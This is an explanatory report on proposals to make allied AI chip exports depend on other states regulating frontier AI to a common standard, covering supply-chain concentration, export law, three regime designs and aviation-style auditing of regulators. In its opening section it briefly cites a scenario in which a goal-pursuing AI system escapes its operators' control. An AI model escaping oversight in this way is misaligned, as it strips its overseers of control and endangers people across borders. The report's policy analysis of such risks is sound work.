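# Coordinating national AI regulators through shared control of chip exports

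## Why national AI rules need partners, and why chips are the proposed lever

Several researchers have proposed that allied states regulate frontier artificial intelligence (AI) at home to a common standard and withhold AI chips from states that do not. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Training and running these systems takes very large amounts of computing power, or compute, and the specialised chips that supply it come from companies in a handful of countries. Some of those countries already apply export controls to the chips. These laws require a government licence before listed goods, software or technology go to certain places, users or uses. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) propose also using these laws to hold governments to shared rules on AI safety.

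### The cost of regulating alone

A government that makes its AI developers test for dangerous capabilities, guard their models against theft and hold back risky releases imposes costs on its own industry. These rules protect the country only partly, because the worst harms would cross borders. In O'Keefe's two scenarios, someone uses a future system to help engineer a pathogen, or a system that pursues goals with little supervision escapes its operators' control. Either could begin in a country with weak rules and reach one with strict rules.

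Suppose ten states host frontier developers, and each contributes an equal share of a risk that falls on all ten. A state that regulates alone bears the full burden of its rules but removes at most a tenth of the danger it faces, and less if some of its developers move abroad. The other nine benefit from its restraint whether or not they copy it, so each has a reason to wait. Some may even loosen their laws to attract capital and talent, which is the race to the bottom that O'Keefe wants common rules to prevent.

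*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) likens a lone AI regulator to a country with high labour standards under globalisation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a different mechanism, in which governments that see AI as a race against a rival delay or weaken constraints for fear of losing, while still professing support for "responsible AI". The threat of losing chips may make a government reconsider weak rules if it keeps them to win investment, because that investment depends on chips. But a government that fears military inferiority may accept the loss and try to make its own chips. Both accounts of the incentives are plausible, though how often firms and states have acted on those incentives is an empirical question.

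### Three ways to bring other states along

An international agency could license and inspect AI companies directly, without going through national governments. Companies could then no longer seek out a weak national regulator. O'Keefe thinks such an agency is "out of reach" for now, because states guard their authority over their own AI industries and nobody yet knows how to design a global regulator accountable enough for them to trust.

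Voluntary cooperation is much less demanding, and governments have practised it since 2023. The first AI Safety Summit, in Britain, produced the Bletchley Declaration that year, and the Seoul Declaration followed in 2024. Several governments also set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models, and linked them in an international network. Belfield lists Britain, the United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada and the EU's AI Office among the network's founders. A state loses no trade if it stays out or joins but does little.

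In this proposal, national AI regulators form a network. Each state keeps its own law and regulator but brings them up to a common minimum, a process known as harmonisation. States that fall short lose access to advanced chips. Belfield would have an international agency certify a state's regime before that state could receive chips, and O'Keefe would expel states that break the commitments.

Let *b* be the safety a state gains from its own rules, *c* what those rules cost it, and *v* the value of the chips it would lose by refusing to regulate. A self-interested state regulates when *b* is greater than *c*, but the penalty of losing chips changes the condition to *b* + *v* being greater than *c*. The scheme therefore depends on *v*, which is large for a country that plans big data centres and imports every chip, and small for one that makes its own chips or does not want to host frontier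 developers. O'Keefe would also reward members by sharing the benefits of frontier AI with them.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* points out that governing compute also requires international cooperation, and that it meets the same obstacles of sovereignty and verification as any other agreement. Cutting off a country's chips as a penalty shifts the burden of cooperation to the states that supply them, each of which could earn money by selling to that country after the others had stopped. This is an improvement only if the suppliers are few and can agree.

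### Why compute

Governments could in principle withhold data, research or skilled people instead of compute. The case for compute is that frontier developers cannot do without it, and outsiders can detect it, measure it and block access to it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, lists all four properties.

The evidence that advanced AI needs large amounts of compute comes from the field's history. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) report in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that the compute used to train notable systems doubled roughly every six months and grew about 350-million-fold in 13 years. Analysts measure training compute in FLOP, single arithmetic operations. Belfield puts OpenAI's GPT-2 at 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP and its successor GPT-4 at 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, 10,000 times as much.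 Developers pay for more compute because of scaling laws, the observed pattern that a model's error on its training task falls smoothly as compute, data and model size grow.

This is an observed pattern and could weaken. Belfield concedes that his scenarios would lose much of their motivation if scaling stopped working, if algorithms improved sharply, or if developers learned to spread training across many sites. Large numbers of chips are also less necessary for using a system than for building one. Serving millions of users takes thousands of chips, but Sastry and colleagues note that a single copy of a finished model can run on relatively little hardware. A chip embargo would therefore do little against a state that wanted to run only a few copies of a stolen or publicly released model.

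Large clusters of chips are hard to hide. A system with eight of Nvidia's H100s, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, draws about 10.2 kilowatts. A cluster of 20,000 H100s needs more than 25 megawatts before cooling and networking, plus an industrial building with permits and a power connection. But satellite images do not show which models the chips are training, and Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that an owner could put a data centre underground.

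Chips are also physical goods, so a seller can refuse to hand them over, an owner can disconnect a user, and a chip that one customer is using is unavailable to everyone else. Ideas and data are much harder to restrict. The US government tried to limit access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed, and anyone who has downloaded a paper or a dataset can easily copy it.

Governments can write rules with numerical thresholds because chip performance can be measured. US export law uses total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. Counting the world's chips is less exact. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from a research institute, converts each model into H100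 equivalents, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put cumulative world capacity at more than 15 million H100 equivalents. The institute works from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports, and most of its 90% confidence intervals span a factor of about two. Its estimates are precise enough to show which companies hold a lot of compute, but not nearly precise enough to reveal that a few thousand chips are missing.

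O'Keefe and Belfield both borrow from the control of nuclear materials, but O'Keefe acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect because AI chips have many civilian uses, while highly enriched uranium has few. A state that loses access to chips therefore loses far more than the ability to build dangerous systems, which makes the threat of cutting off chips stronger but also harder to justify.

### Who makes the chips

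Compute is also attractive as a lever because very few companies can supply it. Sastry and colleagues treat this concentration as a separate property, and it determines which governments could apply the penalty.

**Design.** Epoch AI tracks five chip designers that together account for the large majority of AI computing capacity. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD are American, and Huawei is Chinese. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, puts Nvidia's share of the market for AI chips, also called AI accelerators, at over 80%. Sales figures understate Google's share of computing capacity because it designs chips largely for its own use. Epoch AI estimates that Google held more AI computing capacity than any other company at the end of 2025, mostly on its own chips.

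**Fabrication.** Most chip designers own no factories and hire a foundry, a contract manufacturer, to make their chips. Taiwan's TSMC had 72.5% of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, South Korea's Samsung had 5.9% and China's SMIC had 5.4%, according to figures from the market tracker TrendForce reported in The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). TSMC's share for all of 2024 was 64.4%, according to Evertiq's *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share* (2026), so the market has become more concentrated. These figures cover simple chips for cars and appliances as well as advanced ones. The UN Scientific Advisory Board puts TSMC's share of the most advanced AI chips at about 90%.

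**High-bandwidth memory.** An AI processor needs data faster than ordinary memory can deliver it, so manufacturers stack memory chips and place them beside the processor. South Korean firms dominate this step. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) gives SK hynix 50% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and the American firm Micron 18% (the total is 101%, presumably because of rounding). The Chinese firm CXMT makes the underlying technology, DRAM, which is the standard working memory of computers. It took 9% of the whole DRAM market in the third quarter, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026).

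**Lithography and other equipment.** Foundries print the finest circuit patterns with machines that use extreme ultraviolet light. According to O'Keefe and to Sastry and colleagues, only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines. Other tools deposit, etch and inspect the layers of a chip. Their leading makers include Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan.

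During assembly, a packaging plant joins the processor and its memory into one unit. TSMC does much of this work for AI chips itself, alongside specialists such as Taiwan's ASE and America's Amkor. Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn then build the units into servers. A chip may cross several borders before anyone uses it, and each crossing gives a government a chance to apply its law.

Many AI developers rent their compute from cloud companies that own data centres. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. All five are American, though their chips may be in other countries. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that cloud providers could verify their customers and turn some away. They add that many countries would need to adopt the scheme, because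 AI work would otherwise move to places with lighter oversight.

A supplier state is one whose firms design or make AI chips, their memory or the equipment that produces them. An importer state depends on others for its chips. Belfield finds that there are few suppliers even compared with the nuclear sector. Each dual-use good controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three.

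The United States can stop Nvidia's sales by itself, but it needs other governments' help to stop an excluded country from buying Korean memory and Dutch or Japanese machines to make its own chips. Park (2026) draws that conclusion about China in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, and recalls that Washington had to persuade Japan to restrict chipmaking equipment in 2023, despite the worries of Japanese firms that relied on Chinese customers.

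### What an export control does

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient abroad. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues licences for chips. Whether an exporter needs one depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. When a licence is required, BIS can approve the sale, approve it with conditions, or refuse it. That discretion would let a government offer access to chips in exchange for good behaviour.

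A re-export is a shipment of an item from one foreign country to another while the item is still subject to the export law of the country that controls it. If a distributor in Southeast Asia buys controlled chips and sells them on to China, US law can require a US licence for the second sale too, even if the goods never enter the United States. Without this rule, a buyer could avoid the controls by buying through a middleman in a permitted country.

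An end-use control depends on what the recipient intends to do with the goods. It can apply even to goods that are not on a control list, if the exporter knows they will be used in a weapons programme, for example. A related kind of control depends on who the recipient is. Park reports that in May 2026 the US government issued guidance on when exporters of advanced computing goods need a licence to supply Chinese-headquartered entities outside China. An exporter may therefore need a licence to supply such a buyer even if the data centre is outside China.

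### Two systems that do not meet

Governments have thus built much of what the proposals call for, but for a different reason. The US controls of October 2022 barred sales to Chinese organisations of the chips most relevant to AI and restricted the equipment for making them. They were meant to hold back a strategic rival, above all its military, and did not depend on the quality of a buyer's AI safety law. Belfield, writing in 2024, named China alongside the United States, the EU and Britain as places where frontier AI regulation had become government policy, yet China was the main target of the chip controls. A country with no frontier AI law could import chips if American officials trusted it not to pass them on.

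The safety institutes and summit declarations address the risks of AI systems but carry no trade penalty. By December 2026, no supplier state had made its chip licences depend on whether the importing country regulated frontier AI to a common standard. To link the two, someone would have to judge which national regulators are good enough, and supplier states would have to act on that judgment even when refusing a sale costs their own companies money.

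## Three designs for an allied regime

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify whether a state's regulatory system meets a common standard, an approach called jurisdictional certification. National regulators would oversee companies and models. O'Keefe and Belfield rely more on cutting off chips as a penalty and borrow more from the control of nuclear technology.

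### Certifying states instead of companies

Under this scheme, governments with advanced AI industries first regulate their own developers through licences and liability for harm. They then help other governments set up similar agencies, and the IAIO works with the regulators to write minimum standards. Before it certifies a state, the IAIO checks that the state has put the standards into law and can reliably enforce them. International bodies for aviation, shipping and money laundering already audit governments in a similar way.

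Trager and colleagues sketch a possible standard with three kinds of licence. A company that trains large models would need one licence for itself and another for each model above a threshold, for example 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. (GPT-4 used about 20 times that amount.) Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need a licence too. Their operators would have to account for every chip they bought and refuse to serve unlicensed developers.

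The main reason to certify states is to protect developers' secrets. An inspector who examines a leading developer closely may learn how it builds its models, so governments are unlikely to welcome inspectors from an international body. In this scheme, the national agency inspects the developer and the IAIO assesses the agency. But the IAIO then knows less about the technology it writes rules for. If a developer found a way to train models with a tenth of the usual compute, a threshold in FLOP would be far too high, and perhaps only the developer's home regulator would know. Trager and colleagues suggest that a state could recommend a new standard without giving the technical reason, though they expect these recommendations to persuade fewer governments.

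A state too small to run its own agency could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies, while keeping the power to punish them.

The scheme covers only civilian AI, which Trager and colleagues define as everything except systems that a state builds under its direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence or intelligence. They thought military arms control was desirable but too slow to wait for. This exclusion leaves a large gap, because a government could regulate its companies well, earn a certificate, import chips and use some of them to train a dangerous system for its own armed forces.

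### Import bans on AI from uncertified states

Trager and colleagues would enforce the standards first of all by having each member ban imports of AI products whose supply chain includes an uncertified state. The ban would be very broad, since under their list of members' duties, companies could use only AI from certified states to develop the products they export to members.

Suppose a company in an uncertified state trains a model, and a carmaker in a certified state uses it to design a braking system. Other members would have to refuse the car, even though the carmaker's own state is certified. The carmaker would have a reason to switch models, and the company that lost the carmaker as a customer would have a reason to ask its government for better regulation.

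A customs officer cannot tell by looking at a car which AI model helped design it. The timber trade has a similar problem, because certified wood looks like any other wood, and auditors solve it by following the wood from owner to owner. Trager and colleagues point to comparable techniques for marking the origin of digital files, but concede that software is harder to control than physical goods and that the law would have to develop further. An engineer can also copy a model's suggestion into a drawing without leaving any mark. An import ban would probably work well against AI services that a foreign developer sells under its own name, but badly against AI used three steps earlier in a supply chain.

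The effect of an import ban also depends on what the uncertified state wants AI for. A country that hopes to sell AI products abroad would lose a great deal if the large markets closed, but one that develops AI for its own army or home market would lose almost nothing, and only the denial of chips would affect it. Trager and colleagues treat chip controls as an optional addition to the import ban. Certification would be necessary but not sufficient for receiving chips, so a supplier state could still refuse a certified country on national security grounds.

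World Trade Organization treaties let governments restrict trade to protect life and health or their essential security interests. A restriction may have to pass a necessity test, which weighs the importance of the goal, how much the measure contributes to it, the harm to trade and whether a milder alternative is available. Trager and colleagues expect the controls to pass if they reduce the risks of AI effectively. They are less sure that the exceptions cover rules about how a company made a product, rather than the product itself, and say only that this is arguable. Banning a perfectly safe car because of the software its designers used is a rule of this kind, so the broadest uses of the import ban have the weakest legal basis.

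### Enforcement as a condition of certification

The free riding that discourages states from regulating alone also weakens penalties against outsiders, since each member would rather leave the punishing to others. To address this, Trager and colleagues propose that, after a transition period, a state could keep its certificate only if its own law restricted AI trade with uncertified states. A member that continued to trade with an outsider would lose its certificate and face the same restrictions. Punishing violators would then be the default, and governments that wanted to avoid it would have to organise to change the rules.

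Leaving aside any gain in safety, this threat gets a member to enforce the ban when the value of its AI trade with other members (*t*) is greater than the value of the AI trade with outsiders that it gives up (*e*). Each new member raises *t* for the rest and lowers *e*, so a large club meets this condition easily. But the first state to pass such a law has no fellow members, so its *t* is zero and it has no trade within the club to offset the loss of *e*.

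Large members are a problem even after the club exists. Suppose there is one large market, worth 4 units of trade to each partner, and four small markets worth 1 unit each. Staying in the club means giving up trade with outsiders, which is worth 5 units to every member. A small member stays because its trade within the club is worth 7 units, 4 from the large market and 3 from the other small ones. The large member's trade within the club is worth only 4, so it stays only if it values the gain in safety at more than 1. If it leaves, each small member would have to give up 9 units of trade with outsiders to keep 3 within the club, and would leave as well.

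Trager and colleagues acknowledge both weaknesses. They say that founding such a club would probably take more political will than a looser agreement that only asks members to pass trade laws, and that if a few key markets left, many others could follow. So the device moves most of the collective-action problem to the founding stage, and it returns whenever a large member wants to leave. The device may still be worth having, since each government needs to win the domestic argument once instead of at every violation. Trager and colleagues say a similar requirement has worked well in parts of maritime regulation.

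The transition period also helps, because states can join before they have to give up any trade, and the club may have grown by the time the duty begins. It does not help with a member that passes the law but rarely applies it. The IAIO would have to notice and withdraw the certificate, and all the other members would have to cut that country off. They might do that to a small country, but they would be much less likely to do it to the United States, which they depend on for chips.

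For chips in particular, the burden of enforcement falls very unevenly. A country with no chip industry loses no sales by banning chip exports to outsiders, so the losses fall on the few supplier states. The chip embargo therefore depends on agreement among those states' governments. Support from fifty importer states would add little to that agreement and could not replace it. By contrast, every country with a sizeable market can contribute to the import ban.

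Trager and colleagues also described an easier way to start, in which a group of aligned countries sets standards for itself and admits others later. These countries would share sensitive information more readily and could agree faster, but states outside the group would have less reason to see its standards as legitimate. They recommended trying this alongside global talks, and wanted governments to use a world summit to agree on the regime's structure within six months. The Bletchley summit, held two months after they published, produced no such plan.

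### Chips for Peace

O'Keefe named his proposal after "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 speech on sharing civilian nuclear technology. Members would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits, and stopping non-members from acquiring high-risk systems.

The safety rules would be narrow. Developers would test a frontier model for specific dangerous capabilities before releasing it. If the model could contribute meaningfully to a large-scale disaster, common rules would determine whether and how the developer might release it. Otherwise, only national law would apply after testing. Governments would find the developers by monitoring the companies that rent out the most compute.

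Under benefit-sharing, leading AI states give other members access, money or capacity to compensate them for what they give up by following the rules. Nonproliferation keeps outsiders from undercutting the rules. It would include export controls on chips, and perhaps on large amounts of cloud computing and on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Members would also have to protect those weights from theft.

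These commitments can conflict. A state that receives chips and model weights as benefits could leave the agreement and keep both. O'Keefe therefore wants benefits that help the recipient but remain safe if it defects. This favours online access to models, which the provider can switch off. A large data centre on the recipient's own soil would be the most useful benefit, but also the riskiest.

Members would negotiate standards, which a central intergovernmental organisation would publish. The standards would not bind states directly, so each member would have to write them into its own law. O'Keefe lists several ways to detect a member that falls short: the organisation's experts could inspect it, other members could review it, and powerful states could use their intelligence services and diplomats. A member that failed to comply would risk expulsion, and with it the loss of frontier AI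 hardware and software.

O'Keefe does not say who would decide on an expulsion. If the organisation decides by vote, other governments could tell the United States where Nvidia may sell. If the United States decides alone, other members have no protection against being expelled over an unrelated dispute. He suggests that the agreement could at first resemble COCOM, the committee Western states used to coordinate their export controls during the Cold War, and that members might later want procedures to restrain the most powerful among them.

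He acknowledges that the scheme probably works best if private companies do most frontier development and if members regulate them rigorously and in good faith. Both assumptions may fail, he adds, because governments that see AI as vital to national security may build their own systems or regulate their leading companies leniently.

The assumption about private companies still looked fairly sound at the start of 2026, since Epoch AI estimated that companies, not governments, held most of the hardware. But a company that owns a data centre can still adapt a model under a government contract, and ownership figures do not measure how often this happens.

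Good faith is harder to measure. JOLT Digest's *Seizing Global AI Regulation*, a reply to O'Keefe by a Harvard law student, notes that the US government withdrew President Biden's executive order on AI, had no comprehensive federal AI law and relied heavily on companies' voluntary commitments. This weakens the core of the proposal, because Washington can hardly deny chips to other countries for lacking rules that it does not impose on its own developers.

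In other countries, the form of the law may be a bigger obstacle than the government's intentions. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts 127 prohibitions in the AI rules of its sample. Most concern manipulation, children's safety, or human rights and justice, where older laws already forbade the conduct. Only a handful of jurisdictions prohibit AI systems for their capabilities, the closest match to O'Keefe's test for dangerous capabilities. Some countries, including France, Germany and Singapore, use only absolute bans, while others permit an activity subject to conditions. A treaty drafted in one form does not fit easily into the law of a country that uses the other.

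### An agency and a chip agreement

Belfield divides the work between two institutions, as governments did for nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, sets safeguards for civilian nuclear activities and carries out inspections. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) followed about a decade later. Its Article III bars members from exporting nuclear material, or equipment for processing it, to states that do not comply with the IAEA's safeguards.

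Belfield's counterpart to the IAEA is an International AI Agency (IAIA). It would develop safeguards for frontier AI, monitor compliance with them, and promote research and access. He expects it to grow out of the existing network of AI safety institutes. The institutes would compare their testing methods, and any method they all adopted would in effect become a standard. Monitoring could begin with checking whether companies had published the safety policies they promised. Later the agency could monitor chips remotely, using cryptography to keep the computations secret, and eventually send auditors to data centres.

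This would bring the agency closer to individual companies than the IAIO. Belfield says the IAIO would monitor jurisdictions while his agency would monitor projects, meaning companies and their computing clusters, though he considers this a difference of degree. Closer monitoring would catch a national regulator that certified everything its companies did. It would also raise the same fear of leaked secrets that led Trager and colleagues to keep international inspectors out. Belfield would inspect only the largest clusters, and perhaps randomly chosen chips, to check for tampering with the monitoring equipment.

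Under the Secure Chips Agreement, the counterpart to the NPT, members would not export large quantities of state-of-the-art AI chips to any state whose regulation the agency had not certified. The restriction would not affect most of the electronics trade, since Belfield puts these chips at less than 1% of all high-end chips. A state could regain access by complying. Belfield says that participating states could then "reassess", but like O'Keefe he does not explain how they would decide.

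He thinks supplier states would have their own reasons to take part. A government that regulates its developers does not want a compute haven abroad, meaning a state that attracts AI development with large data centres and weak oversight. Selling chips to such a state would endanger the seller and undercut its industry. This gives suppliers a good reason to act together, though each would still be tempted to sell after the others had stopped.

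Belfield would build the agreement in phases. Governments would first register and audit advanced chips, and then require security features in the hardware. They would withhold chips from states outside the agency only in the final phase. The earlier phases serve the existing export controls, so governments could carry them out for national security reasons and decide much later whether to use the same measures for AI safety. He expects the whole process to take years or decades. He also proposes a US-led project to train frontier models jointly with allies, and suggests that joining the project might require membership of the chip agreement.

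| | International AI Organization | Chips for Peace | International AI Agency and Secure Chips Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets standards | The organisation, with national regulators and companies | Members, by negotiation; a central organisation publishes the result | The agency, building on AI safety institutes and summits |
| Who checks | The organisation audits states and monitors companies on request | The organisation's experts, other members and powerful states | National regulators, with the agency monitoring companies and data centres |
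| What members withhold | Access to their markets; optionally chips and other AI inputs | Frontier AI hardware and software | Large quantities of state-of-the-art chips |
| From whom | Uncertified states | Non-members and expelled members | States without the agency's certification |
| Who decides on expulsion | The organisation, by withdrawing certification; the make-up of its board is open | Not specified | Not specified |
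| Whether China may join | Yes in principle | Left open | Probably not the agency; certification could in principle restore access to chips |

Belfield argues that his design, the Secure Chips Agreement, has a stronger penalty than the IAIO because the aviation, shipping and money-laundering bodies that inspired the IAIO are not backed by a non-proliferation regime. He is right about those bodies but understates the IAIO's penalties, which would include the import ban and could include chip controls. The real difference is that the IAIO relies first on many countries closing their markets, while the Secure Chips Agreement relies first on a few countries refusing to sell chips.

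### How far the nuclear analogy holds

Belfield compares training a frontier model to enriching uranium. Both need a scarce physical input and a large, expensive plant that outsiders can detect, and both make a product that can be put to civilian or dangerous use. He uses the comparison to answer critics who say nuclear-style controls cannot work on software. He replies that a finished model is software, but producing one takes enormous amounts of equipment and energy.

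That reply works for training but not for a finished model, which, unlike enriched uranium, a thief can copy. A regime that controls only the means of production therefore fails at the first serious leak, so O'Keefe and Belfield both add security rules for developers.

Chips are easier to control than uranium in one respect. New generations quickly make old ones uncompetitive, so a country that wants to stay at the frontier has to keep buying. Belfield concludes that states could not escape the agreement by stockpiling. However, the amount of compute that a given capability requires falls as algorithms improve, so a cluster too small to matter one year may be large enough a few years later, whereas a kilogram of highly enriched uranium is about as dangerous now as it was in 1970. Chips that a state bought before its expulsion can therefore remain useful for some dangerous purposes after they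 stop being commercially competitive.

The politics differ even more. Trager and colleagues point out that the states with nuclear weapons shared an interest in keeping other states from getting them, and that the major powers have no comparable common interest in AI regulation. Belfield sees "a remarkable degree of agreement" among key states that frontier AI could threaten national security. Both claims can be true, because Washington and Beijing may agree that a system is dangerous and each conclude that it should therefore be the first to have it.

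Inspections under the NPT also verify only the claims of states without nuclear weapons. If governments copied this feature, inspectors would visit importer states and skip the countries where most frontier developers work. Neither O'Keefe nor Belfield proposes this, since under their plans members would regulate their own developers too. But Belfield expects critics to call the chip agreement unfair, as many call the NPT, and names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large chip buyers that might resent it.

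Other critics say that the IAEA itself failed. Belfield disagrees, citing its 178 member states and its record of building agreement on safeguards and detecting violations. But he admits that it developed slowly. Its early safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and its model inspection agreement came about 13 years after its founding. O'Keefe likewise warns that nuclear inspection took decades to mature and that AI would need new methods. The nuclear case shows that states will accept intrusive checks in return for access to a technology, but it gives little reason to think they would do so as quickly as AI is advancing.

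### Later variants and replies

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed proposals of this kind in *International Agreements on AI Safety* and found that the suggested thresholds for oversight range from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP of training compute, a 10,000-fold difference. Trager and colleagues' threshold of 10<sup>24</sup> is towards the upper end. Some proposals add a second threshold, above which only a joint international laboratory could develop models.

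Their own treaty would require audits of large models and of the developers' security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risk unacceptable. The network would have power over individual projects, which is far more than the power to certify a state. This would allow a faster response to a dangerous model, but it comes close to the direct international regulation that O'Keefe considered out of reach.

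*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter design, the Compute Pause Button. Under the IAIO or the Secure Chips Agreement, a well-regulated state may buy chips and train ever larger models. The Compute Pause Button would let governments stop all training above a threshold, including in their own countries. It would combine export controls with limits on chip production and with hardware that blocks computation beyond a set amount. A supplier state would give up part of its sales everywhere, rather than its sales to a few badly regulated countries. The paper does not claim that the political will exists or that the hardware is ready.

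JOLT Digest's reply to Chips for Peace supports the proposal but notes that countries receiving the United States' most advanced technology might give nothing back, or use the technology against it. The reply argues for sharing because China could otherwise make the same offer and build its own alliance. It also warns that states left out of the agreement might learn to make their own chips and form a rival bloc, so it recommends inviting countries that could become technologically independent even if they are not fully like-minded. A threat to withhold chips has the least lasting effect on those countries, so the United States and its allies would have to offer them something besides chips.

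## How common standards would be set and national regulators checked

Trager and colleagues, O'Keefe, and Belfield all propose making trade depend on how well a government regulates AI, so someone has to assess governments. In aviation and banking, international bodies have done this for more than two decades. Governments agree on a minimum standard and write it into national law. Auditors examine each country's regulator and publish what they find. A country with serious faults gets time to correct them and loses flights, foreign money or some other benefit if it doesn't.

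The minimum standard can be narrow. Trager and colleagues think governments share many interests where AI threatens public safety. They would let each country set its own rules on subjects such as privacy, where European and American law differ. A narrow standard is easier to negotiate and gives auditors less to check.

### Auditing aviation regulators

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, sets safety standards for international flights. Since 1999 it has also audited the governments that apply them. By the start of 2025 it had audited 187 states, which oversee 99% of international air traffic. Its auditors assess each country's civil aviation authority, but not the airlines and airports which that authority oversees.

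ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*, which covers 2022 to 2024, describes eight subjects that auditors examine. Five concern what a government has set up: an aviation law, detailed regulations, an authority with enough money and people, trained technical staff, and guidance for them to follow. The other three are whether the authority checks airlines and other operators before licensing them, keeps inspecting them afterwards, and makes sure they fix safety problems.

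Auditors work from a standard list, which had 790 questions in the edition they used during those years. A state's score is the share of applicable questions that it satisfies:

score = (satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions) × 100

If a state cannot produce evidence that it complies, ICAO records a finding. To close the finding, the state must correct every deficiency in it and ICAO must verify the evidence. ICAO can check a new statute from its headquarters in Montreal, but it often has to send people to the country to see whether inspectors are doing their jobs. A late or incomplete reply to a mandatory request for information can itself lead to a finding. States can still delay the process, and they had ten audits and other activities postponed between 2022 and 2024.

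The most serious finding is a "significant safety concern". ICAO issues one when a government allows, for example, an airline to keep operating below the minimum requirements, creating an immediate risk to international flights. ICAO sends the technical details to all its members, and each decides how to respond. Nine of these concerns, in six states, were unresolved when ICAO published *USOAP Insight* (2024) in July of that year.

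### Good laws, weaker enforcement

The average score of the 159 states that ICAO had audited under its current method rose from 62.5% in 2014 to 68.7% in 2024. States improved their laws and institutions much more than their enforcement.

| What ICAO assesses | Average score, 2014 (%) | Average score, 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 73.9 | 78.3 |
| Detailed regulations | 65.8 | 74.9 |
| Aviation authority and its resources | 60.8 | 72.6 |
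| Qualified technical staff | 48.5 | 63.2 |
| Guidance and tools for staff | 63.8 | 71.7 |
| Licensing and certification | 69.4 | 74.0 |
| Continuing inspection | 58.6 | 63.1 |
| Resolving safety problems | 55.1 | 57.1 |

The first five scores rose by an average of 9.6 percentage points and the last three by only 3.7. The gap is widest in some poorer regions. In West and Central Africa, states averaged 83% for their aviation laws in 2024 but 36% for resolving safety problems, compared with 85% and 70% in Europe and the North Atlantic. Auditors who read only the laws would have rated the two regions about equal.

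An overall score can hide this problem. Suppose auditors ask an AI regulator ten questions on each of the eight subjects. The regulator passes all 50 questions about its laws, staff and guidance, but only 15 of the 30 about licensing, inspection and enforcement. It scores 65 out of 80, or 81%, although it fails half the questions about what it does in practice. ICAO now calculates a separate score for the last three subjects, and an AI auditor would need to do the same.

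Some states also get worse at oversight. Of 89 repeat audits over the decade, 50 produced a higher score than the previous one, by an average of 20.8 points, and 39 a lower score, by an average of 15.3. A third of ICAO's members still struggle to establish procedures for updating their laws or regulations in time when the international standards change. Both problems would probably be worse in AI, where the technology changes faster and a small agency could lose much of its expertise if a few specialists left for better-paid jobs. A certificate would have to expire after a year or two to be a useful guide to a regulator's current performance.

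ICAO says the audits contributed to the long fall in fatal accidents, along with better technology and other safety measures. It compares the number of accidents with a projection from the accident rate before 2000. This comparison cannot separate the effect of the audits from that of other changes, so the case for auditing regulators rests more on the faults auditors found than on evidence that audits prevented accidents.

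### How the United States gives aviation standards force

Individual countries ban flights, not the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). Under the 1944 Chicago Convention, an airline needs a country's permission to run scheduled services there, and each country can attach conditions. Since 1992 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has used this power to judge foreign regulators.

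The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* covers countries whose airlines fly to the United States, want to do so, or sell seats jointly with a US airline. An FAA team that includes a safety inspector and a lawyer typically spends a week with the foreign authority. The team uses a published checklist of ICAO's standards under the same eight headings. If the authority falls short, the FAA invites it to present its corrections in final discussions before the FAA publishes a rating.

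A country must meet the standards under all eight headings to be rated Category 1. If it fails any one of them, it is rated Category 2, so good laws cannot make up for poor inspection. Airlines from a Category 2 country may keep the US services they had at the time of the assessment but cannot add new ones. A similar rule for chips would let a country keep running its existing data centres but stop it from buying more chips.

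Because the FAA applies standards that other countries helped to write, a government that fails them finds it harder to dismiss the result as American protectionism. The FAA still decides for itself, so a country can satisfy ICAO and wait years for the FAA to restore its rating. ICAO identified a significant safety concern in Thailand in 2015, and the FAA downgraded the country the same year. Thailand resolved ICAO's concern in 2017, but the FAA did not restore its top rating until April 2025, according to Reuters' *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating* (2025). *Thailand Regains FAA Category 1 Status After Nearly a Decade* (2025), published by the Thai regulator, CAAT, dates the FAA's reassessment to November 2024 and mentions 36 findings that CAAT had to correct.

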